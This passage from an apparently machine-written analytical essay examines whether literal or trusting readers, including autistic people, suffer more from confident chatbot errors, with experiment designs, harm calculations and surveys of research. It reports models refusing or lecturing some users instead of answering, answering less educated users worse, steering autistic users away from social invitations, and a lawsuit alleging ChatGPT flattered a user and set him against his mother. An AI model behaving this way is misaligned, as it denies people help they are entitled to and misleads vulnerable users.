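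The interviews also contain examples of caution. One parent said that an instruction as short as "make a pizza" could get a blank stare, partly because the person didn't want to do it wrong. Others described workers who avoided asking for help for fear of being reprimanded or looking incompetent. They might find it easier to question a chatbot, which won't reprimand them. But these accounts are second-hand, and Curry and colleagues had the caregivers, not the workers, try AI during the interviews.

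### An experiment that would test the claim

To test the claim directly, researchers would need to measure how literally people read, record their neurotype, and show them AI answers that are either right or wrong and either confident or hedged. The main outcome would be whether people open another source before giving a final answer.

Chatbots mostly use plain statements, so the confident version could be "It's Asian elephants." For the hedged version, a moderate phrase such as "I think it's Asian elephants" would work better than "I'm not sure, maybe", because people differ more in how they respond to moderate phrases. The wrong answers would have to be plausible, and the right ones easy to find with a quick search.

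Researchers could measure literal reading by introducing a speaker who says "definitely" ten times and is right six times, then asking participants how likely the next "definitely" is to be right. Answers would show how much participants discount the word, from fully at 60% to not at all at 100%. A test of metaphors would be a poor measure because the claim concerns people who don't discount a speaker's certainty. Participants should also rate their trust in chatbots before the main task, so that the chatbot's mistakes don't affect the ratings.

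The two explanations predict different results:

| If the cause is | After a confident wrong answer | After a hedged wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Literal reading | Literal readers check less than others | Literal readers check at least as much as others |
| Ready trust | Trusting readers check less than others | Trusting readers check less than others |

Each could be true or false. The right answers are included to show whether people who check less are bad at telling when to check or just check less overall. If literal readers checked right and wrong answers equally often, the wording would have affected their caution but not their judgement.

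To study neurotype, researchers would first compare autistic and non-autistic participants of similar verbal ability and education, then repeat the comparison while accounting for literal reading and trust. If a gap in the first comparison disappeared in the second, those two traits would probably explain it. If the gap remained, it would need another explanation, such as difficulty using warning signs, which the results of Dando and colleagues may point to.

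Every participant should see the same prepared answers, because in a live conversation some might tell the chatbot that they are autistic. Petrova (2026) reports in *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious stereotypical advice* that this can make the chatbot's advice more cautious. But prepared answers leave out much of ordinary chatbot use. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier experiments on AI advice, and notes that a long conversation could make people better or worse at judging an adviser. A second experiment could let participants ask follow-up questions.

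Participants shouldn't learn which answers were wrong until the end. In this design, hedges would appear equally often on right and wrong answers, so participants who got feedback after each question would soon learn to ignore them.

### How many people the experiment would need

Suppose that 60% of non-autistic people and 70% of autistic people rely on a confident wrong answer, and that each participant judges only one. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% *power*), while accepting a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is then:

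n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.6 and 0.7, and p̄ is their average, 0.65. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The top of the fraction is about 3.56 and the bottom is 0.01, so each group needs about 356 people, or 712 in total. In a trial with 11 people in each group, a gap of ten percentage points would be about one person.

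A study of those 712 people could show only that autistic participants rely more on confident wrong answers. The claim also implies that the gap between the groups should shrink or disappear when the answers are hedged. If 40% of both groups relied on the hedged answers, the gap would be ten percentage points for confident wording and zero for hedged wording. Detecting that change with one judgement per person takes about 730 people for each combination of group and wording, or about 2,900 in total.

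Asking each person several questions reduces the numbers, but by how much depends on how consistent people are. If each person judges k answers of the same kind, and the correlation between any two of their decisions is r, the number needed in each group becomes:

n × (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If each person answers ten questions and their answers correlate at 0.3, the number of people needed per group falls from 356 to about 132. At a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to about 292, because a very consistent person's later answers add little information to the first. The higher correlation may be more realistic, because most participants in the six-question experiment by Yazan and colleagues consulted an outside source either every time or never.

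That consistency helps researchers study the effect of wording. If each person sees both confident and hedged answers, researchers can compare how often the same person checks each kind, which largely cancels out general checking habits. Testing whether literal readers respond more strongly to wording would then take far fewer than 2,900 people. But anyone who always checks or never checks will show no effect of wording, so the study should use questions that many people might or might not check.

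Recruiting enough autistic adults is realistic. Dando and colleagues recruited 201 for their study of lie detection, and Roels and colleagues had 682 in their study of conspiracy beliefs. Researchers would need similar numbers of people with ADHD and of dyslexic people, because a result for one group can't be assumed to hold for another. Adults with intellectual disabilities would probably need simpler questions and a different measure of literal reading, since a task about how often a speaker is right requires understanding probability.

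## When heavier reliance becomes greater harm

Harm depends on how often people rely on wrong answers, but also on how many of the answers are wrong and what happens to someone who acts on one. An experiment showing that autistic people rely on confident AI errors more often than others do would therefore not, by itself, show that they are harmed more overall.

### Three factors in expected harm

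A person's *expected harm* is the average loss from mistakes per answer they read:

expected harm = P(wrong) × P(act | wrong) × L

The expected harm per answer is P(wrong) × P(act | wrong) × L, where P(wrong) is the chance that the answer is wrong, P(act | wrong) is the chance that the person acts on it when it is wrong, and L is the average loss when they do. If 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and a user acts on 60% of those and loses an average of £10 each time, the expected harm is 0.1 × 0.6 × £10, or 60p per answer.

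Groups can differ in any of the three factors:

| Group | Expected harm per answer |
|---|---|
| Starting point | £0.60 |
| 15% of answers are wrong, not 10% | £0.90 |
| Acts on 75% of wrong answers, not 60% | £0.75 |
| A mistake costs £20, not £10 | £1.20 |
| All three differences together | £2.25 |

Literal and trusting readers are a concern mainly because they may act on wrong answers more often, but they can't act on more than 100% of them. In the experiment by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, people relied on plain answers 86% of the time. If they relied on wrong answers at the same rate, a group that relied on every wrong answer would suffer only about 16% more harm than they did. The harm from each mistake has no such limit, and one mistake can do a hundred times as much harm as another.

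The formula gives the harm per answer. Someone who asks a chatbot five times as many questions can expect five times the total harm and five times the total benefit.

### Why relying more often can leave someone better off

Imagine Ruth and Colin each read the same 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and neither can tell which. Ruth relies on 60% of the answers, so she acts on 540 right answers and 60 wrong ones. Colin relies on 75%, so he acts on 675 right answers and 75 wrong ones. He acts on 15 more wrong answers than Ruth and 135 more right ones.

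If each useful action gains one point, each harmful action loses c points, and ignoring an answer changes nothing, Ruth's total is 540 − 60c and Colin's is 675 − 75c. Colin gains 135 more points than Ruth and loses 15c more, so he does better when c is below 9. If a right answer saves five minutes of searching and a wrong one wastes half an hour, c is 6, and Colin scores 225 points to Ruth's 180.

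When c is above 9, both lose points and would do best to ignore the chatbot. So for people who can't tell right answers from wrong ones, the best policy is to rely on all of the chatbot's answers or none of them, depending on how much harm a mistake does.

The break-even point also depends on the chatbot's accuracy. In tests on questions about recent news, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found about one error in every 22 answers from Gemini 3 Flash and one in every seven from GPT-5. At those rates, relying on every answer from Gemini 3 Flash is a net benefit as long as a mistake does less than 21 times as much harm as a right answer does good. For GPT-5, the harm must be less than six times the good.

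Now suppose Ruth gets better at noticing when an answer looks doubtful. She relies on 65% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, which makes 585 useful actions and 20 harmful ones. She still relies on about 600 answers, but she takes only a third as many harmful actions. Colin now does better than her only if 90 is more than 55c, so c must be below about 1.6.

| | Score if c = 1 | Score if c = 5 | Score if c = 10 |
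|---|---|---|---|
| Colin, who relies on 75% of all answers | 600 | 300 | −75 |
| Ruth, when she relies on 60% of all answers | 480 | 240 | −60 |
| Ruth, when she relies on 65% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones | 565 | 485 | 385 |

Unless mistakes do very little harm, failing to tell right answers from wrong ones does more damage than relying on AI often. This affects how worrying the earlier results are. The more trusting participants in Yazan and colleagues' six-question experiment were like Colin, since their extra right answers made up for their extra mistakes.

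The lie-detection experiment by Dando and colleagues is more troubling, because autistic participants believed more of the lies but no more of the true accounts. If both groups treated Ruth and Colin's 1,000 answers as they treated the lies and true accounts in the experiment, the autistic group would take 74 harmful actions and about 615 useful ones, compared with 56 and about 632 for the other group. The autistic group would do worse for any value of c. But nobody has shown that these rates apply to chatbots.

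### Whether some people get more wrong answers

A group could get more wrong answers because of the subjects its members ask about. Autistic people presumably ask about autism more than most people do, and Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026), in *When Machines Get It Wrong*, report that AI models do badly on that subject. They asked 178 people in Spain whether they agreed with 18 myths (such as "Autistic people have no empathy") and 10 facts. They put the same statements to versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini from May 2025. The reported error rate was 36.2% for people and 44.8% for the models, which ranged from 41.6% for GPT-4 to 48.7% for Gemini. According to the paper, the models did worst on myths about autistic people's social and emotional lives, and did better than people on myths that scientists have often debunked, such as the claim that screens cause autism.

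These headline figures don't match the detailed results. On average, about 22% of people agreed with each myth, and about 28% failed to agree with each fact. That makes an overall error rate of about 24%, not 36.2%. The paper doesn't give the models' results for each statement, so readers can't check the models' error rate in the same way.

The researchers may have averaged agreement across all statements, true and false. Doing that with the published figures gives 37% for people, close to the reported rate. But someone who answered everything correctly would score 31% on that measure, so a higher score would not necessarily mean more mistakes. This explanation is a guess, but the mismatch makes the study weak evidence that the models did worse than the public.

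The study also compares models with people, whereas the harm formula requires comparing the models' answers about autism with their answers on other subjects. If chatbots do repeat myths about autism, they mislead anyone who asks, including parents and employers. An autistic person can often check a claim about empathy against their own experience, which an employer can't do.

A chatbot might also give some people worse answers to the same question. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and a small version of Llama 3 by putting a short user biography before 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. One biography introduced a Harvard-educated neuroscientist, and another Alexei, who wrote in broken English that his Russian village had "not much school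 there".

On the misconception questions, all three models did significantly worse for less educated users and for non-native speakers than they did without a biography. The results for science questions varied more between models. In one comparison, the biographies differed only in education and country:

| User in the biography | Claude Opus, science questions answered correctly | GPT-4, science questions answered correctly |
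|---|---|---|
| No biography | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| Highly educated, United States | 94.1% | 95.4% |
| Highly educated, Iran | 94.8% | 96.0% |
| Less educated, United States | 91.7% | 96.2% |
| Less educated, Iran | 69.3% | 95.4% |

Claude missed some correct answers because it refused to answer. Over the two sets of questions, it refused less educated foreign users 10.9% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The researchers judged about 44% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking. A refusal unfairly denies someone a useful answer, but it can't mislead them as a confident error can. In the example, refusals would lower the number of useful actions without adding harmful ones.

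Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may be partly responsible, because raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe. They also acknowledge that their invented biographies were caricatures and that people don't usually introduce themselves to a chatbot this way. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that revealing the same kind of user through an explicit description, a name or an earlier conversation sometimes moved a model's accuracy in opposite directions. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that subtler signs of race, gender and age in a user's writing also affected answers about medicine and salaries.

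In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing the worry about trusting readers. They told models that the person asking was either sceptical or credulous. One credulous user was described as a casual reader of Wikipedia who never checked its sources or dates. Claude Sonnet 3 got 87.6% of trivia questions right with no description of the user, 78.3% for sceptical users and 49.4% for credulous ones. It often lectured the credulous users about critical thinking instead of answering.

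The newer Claude Sonnet 3.5 mostly stopped doing this and got at least 91% of the trivia questions right for everyone. On a harder set of short factual questions, its accuracy fell from 31.5% with no description of the user to 16.0% for sceptical users and 14.5% for credulous ones. Describing the user's attitude therefore lowered accuracy almost as much for sceptical users as for credulous ones.

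The models that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested had all come out by mid-2024, although the paper appeared in conference proceedings in March 2026. Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, tested the leading models of late 2026 and found almost no difference between users. Xia rewrote the patient's account in 400 hospital cases in six styles, including anxious, dialectal and poorly educated, while keeping the medical facts the same. In Chinese, GPT-6.2 Astra gave the right diagnosis in 97.9% to 99.1% of cases, depending on the style, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 97.5% to 98.2%. None of the five leading models varied by as much as three percentage points.

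However, Xia's test gave the models all the relevant facts at once. In a conversation, a patient might leave out a symptom, and the chatbot might not ask about it. Xia cites an earlier 2026 study by Omar and colleagues in which patients' communication style did change the advice they got in conversation.

Other tests from 2026 still find differences. Abroms (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, asked six widely used models for help with quitting smoking on behalf of 12 invented users. Every model named approved prescription medicines less often to teenagers than to adults, by 32 to 67 percentage points. Some of this may be sensible caution about medicines for teenagers. But knowing less isn't always a disadvantage. In five of the six models, users who presented themselves as healthcare experts got fewer facts than users who claimed no expertise.

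Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested 34 open models in *Lost in Translation* and found that poor English also had a small effect on writing tasks. They rated several aspects of each request's English from 1 to 4, and each extra point raised the rated quality of the response by 0.04 to 0.14 on a five-point scale.

These studies show that some models have given worse answers to some kinds of users, but none of them measured how literally anyone reads. There is no good evidence that today's leading chatbots give more wrong answers to literal or trusting readers than to other people.

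### What a wrong answer costs

The same mistake can do one person far more harm than another. Someone who misunderstands a rule about sick pay may mention it to a partner or colleague, who corrects them before it does any harm. If other people catch a share q of someone's mistakes in time, the average loss per mistake falls from L to (1 − q) × L. If an uncaught mistake costs £10, a person whose friends catch half of their mistakes loses £5 per mistake on average, while a more isolated person whose friends catch one in ten loses £9. The isolated person loses 80% more, even if both use the same chatbot and rely on it equally often.

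Some autistic people may be at greater risk from AI errors. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, cite research showing that autistic people have much higher unemployment than the general population and face barriers to getting healthcare. They also note that isolation leads some autistic people to chatbots for company and advice. Bad advice about a dispute with a manager does more harm if another job would be hard to find, and bad medical advice does more harm if there is no doctor to correct it. But researchers don't appear to have measured how much harm AI errors do to autistic people, or to anyone else in these groups.

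A chatbot's advice could also make someone more isolated. Wohn and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, for advice about everyday dilemmas and collected 345,000 responses. On average, the models were about 2.4 times as likely to recommend declining a social invitation when the user said they were autistic. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining 74% of the time for autistic users and less than 16% of the time when the user didn't mention autism.

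Whether this advice is wrong depends on the person. Some of the 11 autistic adults the researchers interviewed found this kind of caution supportive, while others found it infantilizing. Staying at home may be the right choice for someone who is exhausted. But a person who follows such advice every week could end up with fewer friends who would notice when the AI is wrong.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) cites an experiment in which the safety rating for identical advice fell from 5 to 3 out of 7 when the evaluator considered a highly vulnerable user's circumstances. The users were invented, and the ratings are judgements about risk, not records of injuries.

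Higher stakes can also increase the benefit of a right answer. Someone who can't get a doctor's appointment has more to lose from bad medical advice but also more to gain from good advice, because the alternative may be no advice. If both the gain and the loss double, c stays the same, and so does the point at which heavier reliance starts to do more harm than good. Vulnerable people have a reason to rely less than others only if their losses from wrong answers grow by a larger factor than their gains from right ones.

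### Jacob Irwin's lawsuit

Jacob Irwin, a cybersecurity worker from Wisconsin who is on the autism spectrum, is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over a much more serious harm. His suit is one of seven that two legal groups brought against the company in California in November 2025, as Steakin reported for ABC News in *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis* (2025). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists it among product liability cases about ChatGPT. The following allegations, which Irwin's lawyers would have to prove, come from Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025).

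According to the complaint, Irwin had used ChatGPT for two years, mostly for work, when he began discussing physics with it in April 2025. He was 29 and had no history of psychiatric problems. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, praised his theory of faster-than-light travel and told him, "your paper holds up shockingly well". In late May he sent it 1,460 messages in 48 hours.

A few days later his mother took him to an emergency room, and he went into psychiatric care four times before the end of August. A psychiatrist diagnosed a brief psychotic disorder "likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions". According to the complaint, he spent 63 days in hospital, although the stays it gives dates for add up to between 53 and 57. He also lost his home.

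An OpenAI spokesperson told ABC News that the situation was "incredibly heartbreaking" and that the company was reviewing the filings. The spokesperson added that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

If the allegations are true, Irwin relied on wrong answers and suffered a terrible loss, but it isn't clear that literal reading had anything to do with it. The complaint blames OpenAI for designing a chatbot that flatters and agrees with its users, a tendency some autistic users had warned each other about on social media. It also describes Irwin as having doubts. When he said he couldn't believe he had made such a discovery, ChatGPT assured him that he had "built something real".

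He also had his mother to check with. He told ChatGPT that talking with her had "grounded" him, and it replied that she had looked at him as if he were still 12. On this account, the chatbot made him less likely to listen to the person who could have caught the mistake. Having family nearby may therefore protect people less when a chatbot argues against the family's advice than when it only gets a fact wrong.

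Rare disasters can also change whether heavier reliance does more good than harm. Suppose an ordinary mistake loses someone two points, but one mistake in 10,000 loses them 100,000. The average loss per mistake is then about 12 points, well above the break-even point of 9 for Ruth and Colin when neither could spot errors. Nearly everyone who relied as heavily as Colin would still be better off, but the few disasters would make heavy reliance do more harm than good overall.

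However, one case can't show that autistic people suffer such harm more often than others. That would take a comparison of two rates:

relative risk = (harmed autistic users ÷ all autistic users) / (harmed other users ÷ all other users)

If Irwin's allegations are true, his case adds one to the number of harmed autistic users, but the other three numbers are still unknown. If autistic people used chatbots as much as everyone else and faced the same risk, 100 harmed users would still include one or two autistic people, matching their share of the population. Lawyers and journalists also choose which cases to pursue, so public cases are not a random sample.

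A single case can't show whether a chatbot caused the harm, because people can develop mania or psychosis without using one. Hospitals could help by recording chatbot use and any autism diagnosis for everyone they admit with a first episode of psychosis. To compare the risks, researchers would also need a survey of how many autistic and non-autistic people use chatbots, and how much.

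## Ways of stating uncertainty that do not depend on inference

Readers of "It may be Asian elephants" have to infer how sure the chatbot is, and they don't all infer the same thing. If the chatbot stated its doubt outright, literal readers and everyone else would have the same information.

Suppose a chatbot's best answer to the question about mirrors is Asian elephants, and its answers to questions like this are right 60% of the time. It could word its doubt in at least five ways:

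| Form | Example | What a literal reader would take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague hedge | "It may be Asian elephants." | There is some doubt, which could be slight or serious |
| Word from a defined scale | "It's likely to be Asian elephants", with a key in which "likely" means 55–80% | The chance is 55–80%, for a reader who looks at the key |
| Number | "There's about a 60% chance that it's Asian elephants." | The chance is about 60% |
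| Reason for doubt and something to check | "I think it's Asian elephants, because of a study from 2006. I don't know whether another animal passed the test earlier, so look for mirror studies from before 2006." | What the chatbot doesn't know and what to do about it, but not how likely the answer is to be right |
| General warning | "It's Asian elephants." At the bottom of the screen: "AI can make mistakes." | This answer is certain, although AI is sometimes wrong |

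No study appears to have tested these sentences on literal readers, so the last column is an inference from what the words mean. Researchers have also tried charts and other visual signs of uncertainty, which *U-Lens* (2026) describes, but a chatbot can use these five forms in any written conversation.

### How differently people read "likely"

Vague hedges cause trouble for all kinds of readers. Collins's *Words of estimative probability* describes a survey that asked 1,700 people to put percentages on common phrases. For "likely", 90% of the answers fell between 55% and 90%. For "real possibility", the same share fell between 20% and 80%, so one person could take the phrase to mean that an event was probable and another that it was improbable.

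People seldom notice that they interpret the same words differently. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, Budescu (2016) calls the result "an illusion of communication" because writers and readers each assume that the other understands the words as they do.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that AI models assigned higher probabilities to probability phrases such as "likely" than people did in 20 earlier studies. If a model uses "likely" to mean 80% and a reader takes it to mean 70%, the reader will underestimate the model's confidence.

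### The climate panel's scale

One remedy is to give each word a fixed meaning. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, does this with seven phrases. "Likely" means a probability above 66%, "very likely" means above 90% and "virtually certain" means above 99%.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested whether readers understand phrases such as "very likely" as the panel intends. They showed 223 people 13 sentences adapted from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability its authors had in mind. A quarter of the participants put "very likely" below 70%. Each person read a phrase much the same way across sentences, but people differed widely, and age, sex and general attitudes to climate change didn't explain the differences.

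Some participants had no key to the phrases, some could open one at any time, and others saw the range beside each phrase, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Being able to open the key helped only slightly. People's best estimates fell outside the panel's ranges 53% of the time when the sentence had no numbers and 41% of the time when it did.

Budescu and other colleagues later repeated the test with almost 11,000 people in 17 languages. In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended. Most people put "very likely" at around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Including numbers in the sentence helped again, but only about 40% of those estimates matched the panel's definitions. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma of SciDev.Net that some participants' opinions about the climate may have influenced their answers. Similarly, someone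 who already believes that elephants came first may take "likely (55–80%)" as confirmation.

The panel's scale is also confusing because "likely" officially covers everything above 66%, including 95%, although most people would expect it to stop where "very likely" begins. A strictly literal reader might understand the term more accurately than most people.

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested a scale from the US intelligence services that assigns each phrase a range of probabilities, with no overlap between ranges. They asked 924 people for the lowest, highest and best estimate of what each phrase meant. They measured how well a person's range matched the official one by dividing the part the two ranges shared by the total span the ranges covered together. If someone gives 1–15% for a phrase that officially means 5–20%, the ranges share 10 percentage points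 out of 19, an overlap of 53%.

| Where participants could find the numbers | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a pop-up over the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |

About half of the people who could see the definitions through a link or a pop-up never opened them, even though the instructions mentioned the option. People would probably be no more likely to look up definitions on a chatbot's help page. A defined scale works best when the definition is part of the sentence, but readers then get most of the information from the number.

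People also disagreed more about "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than about "likely" and "very likely". "It's likely to be elephants" may therefore be safer wording than "It's unlikely to be dolphins".

Misreading the scale of risk words in a medicine leaflet can matter. The review *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 people taking statins, which lower cholesterol. Those who read that a side effect was "common" put its chance at 34% on average, while those who saw the equivalent number put it at 8%. For "rare", the averages were 18% and 2%. Overestimating a risk by this much might put someone off a medicine they need.

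Even if readers learned a scale perfectly, the AI would still have to use it correctly. The models that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested often used the climate panel's phrases in the wrong order. They did even worse with a second scale, which described how firm a forecast was, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain".

None of this research measured how literally people read. The largest recent dataset, Kucharski's *CAPphrase* (2026), records how more than 5,000 people interpreted 19 phrases, along with their age, education, country and language background, but not whether they were autistic.

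### What numbers can and can't do

A statement like "There's about a 60% chance" should suit literal readers well, because they can understand it without knowing the speaker's habits. Models can learn to write this way. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trained models to express their internal confidence in either words or numbers, and the numbers matched that confidence about as well as the words did.

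People still misread numbers, though. According to *Beyond Fracture Probability*, patients with a 20% or greater risk of breaking a bone often consider it low or moderate. Many people also react differently to "10 out of 100" and "1 out of 10", although they are equal. Doctors made far fewer mistakes when researchers presented probabilities as counts of people. A chatbot could similarly write "About 6 in 10 of my answers to questions like this are right", which also makes clear what the 60% is a percentage of.

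Numbers may help some readers more than others. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, people who were better with numbers gave ranges closer to the official ones (a correlation of 0.25). A literal reader who struggles with percentages might still prefer words, so giving the word first and the number in brackets, as in "likely (about 60%)", seems a sensible compromise.

Some writers avoid numbers because a number looks like the result of a calculation. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit whose staff resisted for this reason when they had to write "very unlikely (1/10)" in reports. Over eight years, the staff got used to including the numbers and paid more attention to their own estimates.

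Understanding a number also doesn't guarantee a better decision. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no sign of doubt, another saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw doubtful words shaded red. The single score made people less confident in their own answers, but no version reliably made those answers more accurate. The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. The questions were too hard for most people to answer alone, so participants who noticed the doubt may have had no better way to choose an answer.

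### Reasons for doubt and things to check

A chatbot can state what it doesn't know ("I don't know whether another animal passed the test earlier") and tell readers what to check ("look for mirror studies from before 2006"). Readers can use both statements without judging the chatbot's tone. This form might also help people who trust chatbots readily, since their trust gives them a reason to follow the suggestion to check.

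The evidence for stating the reason for uncertainty is mostly indirect. Budescu and colleagues advise climate scientists to say why they are unsure, for instance because of too little data or unreliable measurements. A review of 127 papers on health warnings found that frightening messages worked better when they also explained how to respond to the danger. Nobody appears to have compared a stated reason with an ordinary hedge among people who read literally.

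Chatbots seldom explain their doubts unprompted. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested models on questions that lacked an essential detail, so a model had to guess what the question was about. Of the 471 answers the models attempted, only 27 (5.7%) stated the assumption behind the answer or mentioned that something was missing.

People can also rely on an explanation of doubt instead of checking the answer themselves. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw a score for each step of the reasoning did fewer web searches and opened fewer links than people who saw no scores. They may have felt that the AI had already done the checking. The display didn't suggest anything to check, so a direct suggestion might lead people to check more, but this needs testing.

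A chatbot can also give the wrong reason for its uncertainty. If it says it is unsure about a date when its real mistake is about the species, a careful reader will confirm the date and feel reassured. Length alone can raise people's confidence, so one sentence about the doubt and one about what to check are probably enough.

### What a general warning does

The warning "AI can make mistakes" applies to every answer, so it doesn't help anyone decide which ones to check. Companies use it because it is short and always accurate. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether fuller explanations of the risks would work better for health questions.

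The researchers randomly assigned adults in the United States to five groups and excluded those who failed an attention check, which left 500 people. One group of 116 saw only the standard warning at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first read a series of cards about the risks of AI, each with an example of a bad answer. The cards described either general risks or risks specific to health, and some groups also read about how language models work, including the role of probability in choosing words. Everyone then viewed the same five conversations with ChatGPT, on diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating.

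People who read the cards trusted AI for health information less than people who read the standard warning, averaging 2.73 out of 5 compared with 3.13. The gap is a little under half a standard deviation (d = −0.45, 95% CI −0.66 to −0.24). Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Explaining how the models work had no clear extra effect.

The researchers expected the cards to make people more confident about deciding when to use AI, but the cards didn't. Average confidence was 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 without them, which is not a significant difference. Many participants wrote that people should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how.

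The experiment measured people's confidence in their own judgement but didn't test whether they relied on good answers and rejected bad ones, so the cards could have improved their decisions without making them feel more confident. It also had no group without a warning, so it doesn't show whether the warning "AI can make mistakes" has any effect by itself.

Among people who saw only the standard warning, those who knew least about AI trusted it most and felt surest about when to use it. The cards lowered this group's trust the most, bringing it closer to that of better-informed people. The cards raised confidence about when to use AI only among people who already knew more about it, and lowered that confidence among people with a low need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking less.

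These differences come from exploratory tests, and only the link between AI knowledge and confidence (p = 0.001) would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The test of AI knowledge had just two questions. A fall in confidence isn't always bad, since some of these people may have been too confident before. But the results are a reason not to assume that one warning will work equally well for everyone, including literal readers, whom the experiment didn't identify.

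The effect of the cards also depended on the subject. After reading them, people leaned less towards AI and more towards ordinary web search for medical questions and for help living with a condition. They preferred AI for companionship with or without the cards.

### Clear wording without false certainty

Some researchers see doubt itself as a problem for autistic users. In *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 three tests of social understanding, in English and German. They collected the answers in November 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how today's chatbots hedge.

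One of the tests uses stories in which a character says something awkward without meaning to. In one, Sarah spills coffee on a dress and tells her friend Helen that she had planned to wear it "to your party", but the party was supposed to be a surprise. The questions include why Sarah said it and how Helen felt. GPT-4 scored 92% in both languages, close to the 95% that non-autistic adults scored in an earlier study.

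The researchers also counted answers that contained an uncertainty marker, such as "maybe". The highest share was 42%, for GPT-4 in German. They consider these markers a drawback because users would have to decide for themselves whether an explanation was plausible, and they argue that autistic people need clear guidance. However, they didn't ask any autistic people what they thought of the answers. They acknowledge that the markers could reflect either real uncertainty or a habit of style.

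The figures suggest that at least some of GPT-4's use of uncertainty markers was habit. In German, it got a perfect score on two of the stories in all ten runs, yet 47 of its answers to those stories contained a marker. But a question about why someone said something often has no certain answer, and "probably" may be the honest reply. In a different test, GPT-4 used markers in nearly a third of its answers and people used them in about 6%, but that doesn't show that the people were right to be so sure.

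Holl-Etten and colleagues have a good case against vague answers, but a chatbot can state its doubt clearly. "Sarah may perhaps have forgotten" leaves the reader to guess how much doubt there is. The chatbot could instead say, "I can't tell for certain why Sarah said it. The most likely reason is that she forgot the party was a surprise." This gives one explanation and makes clear that it is likely but not certain. If Sarah were the user's colleague, the chatbot could add, "You could ask her."

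Removing the doubt would make the answer easier to read but misleading. If explanations like this are right 80% of the time and the chatbot states them all as facts, one in five will be wrong with nothing in the wording to show it. Literal readers would suffer most. The autistic participant who asked for a "certainty measure" in a messaging app wanted more information about how uncertain the app's output was. People may not need certainty to trust a source. Terranova and colleagues cite an argument by Yona and colleagues that users can trust an AI with imperfect knowledge as long as it communicates its uncertainty honestly.

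### When the model's confidence is wrong

Better wording can't correct a bad estimate. If a model's internal confidence in the elephant answer is 95%, a chatbot that reports it faithfully will write "95%" or "very likely" and give no reason for doubt. The general warning will still appear, but it also appears with correct answers, so it won't help the reader spot this error.

Precise wording could do more harm than vague wording if the numbers are wrong. Readers can interpret "probably" in light of what they know about chatbots, but "95%" is harder to reinterpret, and a literal reader would accept the figure as stated. Developers should therefore check that a model's numbers match its accuracy before showing them to users.

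*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared hedges placed on exactly the turns where the AI was wrong with hedges based on the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty. With the first kind, people's acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. With the second kind, only 69% of the hedged turns were wrong. Acceptance fell from 87% to 49% on correct turns that were hedged, and rose from 56% to 62% on wrong turns that were not. The overall effects of the AI's own hedges were not statistically significant, so chance may explain some of this. The pattern is still plausible, because people who get used to seeing hedges may assume that an answer without one is safe.

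### Why hedging every answer doesn't work

A developer worried about bad estimates might have the chatbot hedge everything. To see why that fails, consider how much a hedge should change a reader's mind:

odds of being wrong after a hedge = odds before × P(hedge | wrong) / P(hedge | right)

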